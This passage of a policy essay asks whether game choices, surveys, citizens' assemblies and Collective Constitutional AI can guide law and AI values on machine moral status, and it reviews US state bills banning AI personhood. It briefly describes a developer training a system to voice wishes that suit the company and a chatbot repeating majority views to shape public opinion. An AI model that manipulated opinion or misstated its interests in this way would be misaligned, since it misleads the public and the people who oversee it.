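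Reflection also doesn't always improve people's judgment. People who think longer may only find better excuses for what they already wanted, and those who enjoy arguing may talk others out of sound reactions. A player's horror at shooting an android could be an insight that she later reasons away. Researchers could ask the same people before and after they hear the main arguments on each side. A preference that survives the arguments is a better basis for policy than one that disappears, especially if it survives regardless of which side people hear last.

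### Beings that have no vote

All these methods count only human choices. If an AI system has interests, people would decide what it is owed without hearing from it, much as men once decided what women were owed. Some of those people would also own the system and profit from its work.

Defenders can reply that infants and animals have no vote either, yet adults pass laws for their benefit. This is somewhat persuasive, since voters can give weight to beings other than themselves. But those laws often came late, and animals used for profit have fared worse than pets. The same could happen to AI systems that do valuable work.

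Giving the systems a vote would create worse problems. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that a company could copy its systems to create huge numbers of digital voters. A developer could also train a system to ask for whatever suits the company, so its stated wishes would be poor evidence of its interests. A better remedy is to have people speak for the systems, as guardians do for young children, and to establish some protections that a majority cannot remove. Deciding which systems need a guardian still requires evidence about the systems themselves.

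Designers also risk circularity if they teach an AI system the public's current view of AI. Conversations with GPT-4o made people think it worse to harm digital humans, so a chatbot can influence opinion on this subject. If millions of people discuss it with a system that repeats the majority view, later surveys will partly measure the system's effect. Gros and colleagues' plan to keep updating a goal function with public input would not correct this if the system had already influenced the public.

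### Evidence of acceptance, not of moral status

The amount by which evidence should change someone's mind depends on how much likelier it is if a claim is true than if it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

If 80% of players spare an android, that result should not change our estimate of how likely it is that today's chatbots have moral status. Players cannot observe whether a chatbot feels anything, and the scene was not about chatbots, so they would have spared the android just as often whether or not chatbots have feelings. This holds for any number of players.

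The same choices can be evidence about whether people would accept a law, because acceptance depends on attitudes, and attitudes influence choices, though imperfectly. A politician who wants to know whether voters would tolerate a ban on cruelty to androids can learn a little from the 80% figure, but she would learn more from a well-made survey.

Many philosophers treat widely shared and considered moral intuitions as evidence for moral principles, so careful choices might slightly support the principle that a machine that could feel would matter. They would not show that any machine can feel. On the relational view in *Why Care About Robots?*, machines' moral standing depends partly on how people live with them, so attitudes would matter more directly. But the relevant attitudes would be people's attitudes towards machines they live with, not players' attitudes towards a character in a story.

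### Citizens' assemblies and Collective Constitutional AI

Governments can also ask people to reflect together in a citizens' assembly, whose members the organisers choose partly by lot so that they resemble the population. Members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, discuss the subject in small groups and vote on recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64% voted to allow it for any reason. Parliament then put the constitutional ban to a referendum, and 66% of voters chose to remove it.

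An assembly on AI would remedy several weaknesses of game data. Members could reject a badly posed question, decide separately whether AI systems can feel and what would follow if they did, and vote knowing that the result might influence the law. Other problems would remain, because some people decline the invitation, the organisers choose which experts to invite, and a hundred members give only a rough estimate of how opinion divides in a whole country. An assembly mainly produces recommendations with reasons, which a legislature can examine and reject.

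Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, applied public input directly to an AI's values. A constitution here is a list of written principles that a language model uses during training to judge its own answers. About 1,000 Americans voted on proposed principles for a chatbot and could add their own, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements with broad support across groups that otherwise disagreed, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting constitution. The public's constitution and Anthropic's own overlapped by about half.

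This method improves on fitting weights to dilemmas because participants knew they were writing rules for an AI, and anyone can read the rules and object to one of them. It is less deliberative than an assembly, because participants voted on each other's statements without discussing them. All the participants were human, and a statement that AI systems deserve consideration would have needed wide agreement among them to be adopted. Requiring broad support protects minorities among the voters better than simple averaging, but it does not protect a being that only a few voters care about.

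### Laws on AI personhood

AI Frontiers reported that lawmakers in 12 US states had introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, declare that it is not conscious, or both. A legal person can hold rights and duties but need not be conscious; companies, for example, are legal persons. Four states have banned AI personhood.

| State | Status by late 2026 | What the law or bill does |
|---|---|---|
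| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, animals, the environment and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Rules out AI personhood |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI, animals and the environment |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI, software and machines from the legal meaning of "person" |
| Ohio | Bill | Would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from personhood |
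| Missouri | Bill | Would declare AI nonsentient for all purposes of state law, and bar it from marrying |

Tennessee's House passed its law by 93 votes to 2 and its Senate by 26 to 6, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it apparently did not become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation. In September a Kentucky representative announced another bill, which would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Ohio's bill (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*) seems unlikely to pass soon. Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported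 in November that the state would probably adopt no AI rules before its December deadline.

Choice data seem to have played no part in these laws. The sponsor in Ohio appealed to the doctrine that humans bear God's image. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) reports that the sponsors in Tennessee cited chatbots on ballots, robot chief executives and deaths linked to AI companions. *can ai be conscious in ohio*, a summary of a study of the bills, lists religion, human accountability for harm and child safety as the main motives. It also finds that many of the bills are worded almost identically and that legislators took little advice from experts on AI or consciousness. None of these accounts mentions a game, a dilemma site or an opinion survey as a reason for a bill, although a legislator may have had one in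 mind.

Surveys would have only partly supported the sponsors. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 38% of American respondents favoured legal rights for sentient AIs, a much larger minority than the one in Tennessee's legislature. But someone who supports rights for sentient AIs could still vote against personhood for today's software.

A legislature can decide who may own property, but a bill declaring AI nonsentient cannot settle whether a system feels anything. That is a question of fact, and a vote of 94 to 2 is no better evidence on it than agreement among 80% of players. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, objects that none of the laws or bills expires or requires a review when the science changes. It contrasts them with Britain's approach to animals, where a standing committee advises Parliament on sentience as evidence accumulates.

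Opponents of AI personhood have arguments that do not depend on public attitudes either. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that current systems are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, and that granting them even the rights of companies would disempower people. They want natural persons to keep control over AI systems. AI Frontiers is less certain, suggesting that some form of legal status might make advanced systems easier to hold to account, and it prefers narrow bans, for example on voting by AI, to a general one. Both positions depend on what the systems are like and what legal rights would let them do, and choices in games do not provide evidence about either question.

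### What each use would need

Choice data can still be useful for policy. The uses below are ordered from those that require the least evidence to those that require the most. Unless an entry says otherwise, each use also requires the evidence for the ones before it.

1. **Generating hypotheses.** Researchers need only an accurate record of the options and of how many people took each one. The world statistics of *Detroit* are good enough to suggest, for instance, that players are kinder to androids under time pressure.
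2. **Finding which features influence choices.** This requires random variation of one feature at a time and an answer for people who want to treat both sides equally. The Moral Machine provides the first for crashes, and Ladak and colleagues' comparison of artificial beings provides it for machines.
3. **Estimating what the public thinks.** Researchers would have to draw a random sample, record people's reasons and check the answers against differently worded questions. A good survey can do this without any game.
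4. **Forecasting whether people will accept or obey a rule.** The choices would have to predict conduct when protecting a machine costs something, and a forecast made in one country would have to hold in another.
5. **Informing a law on AI.** Legislators would also need evidence about what the systems can feel, which has to come from research on the systems, and recommendations from people who have heard the arguments. The choices would then help mainly with explaining the law and with anticipating resistance.
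6. **Setting an AI's values.** Designers would need a moral justification for each feature that the system weighs, and the consent of the people it will affect. They would also need safeguards for minorities and for any being without a vote, tests of how the system behaves in practice, and a way to revise the values later. No existing dataset of choices about androids or robots comes close to meeting these conditions.
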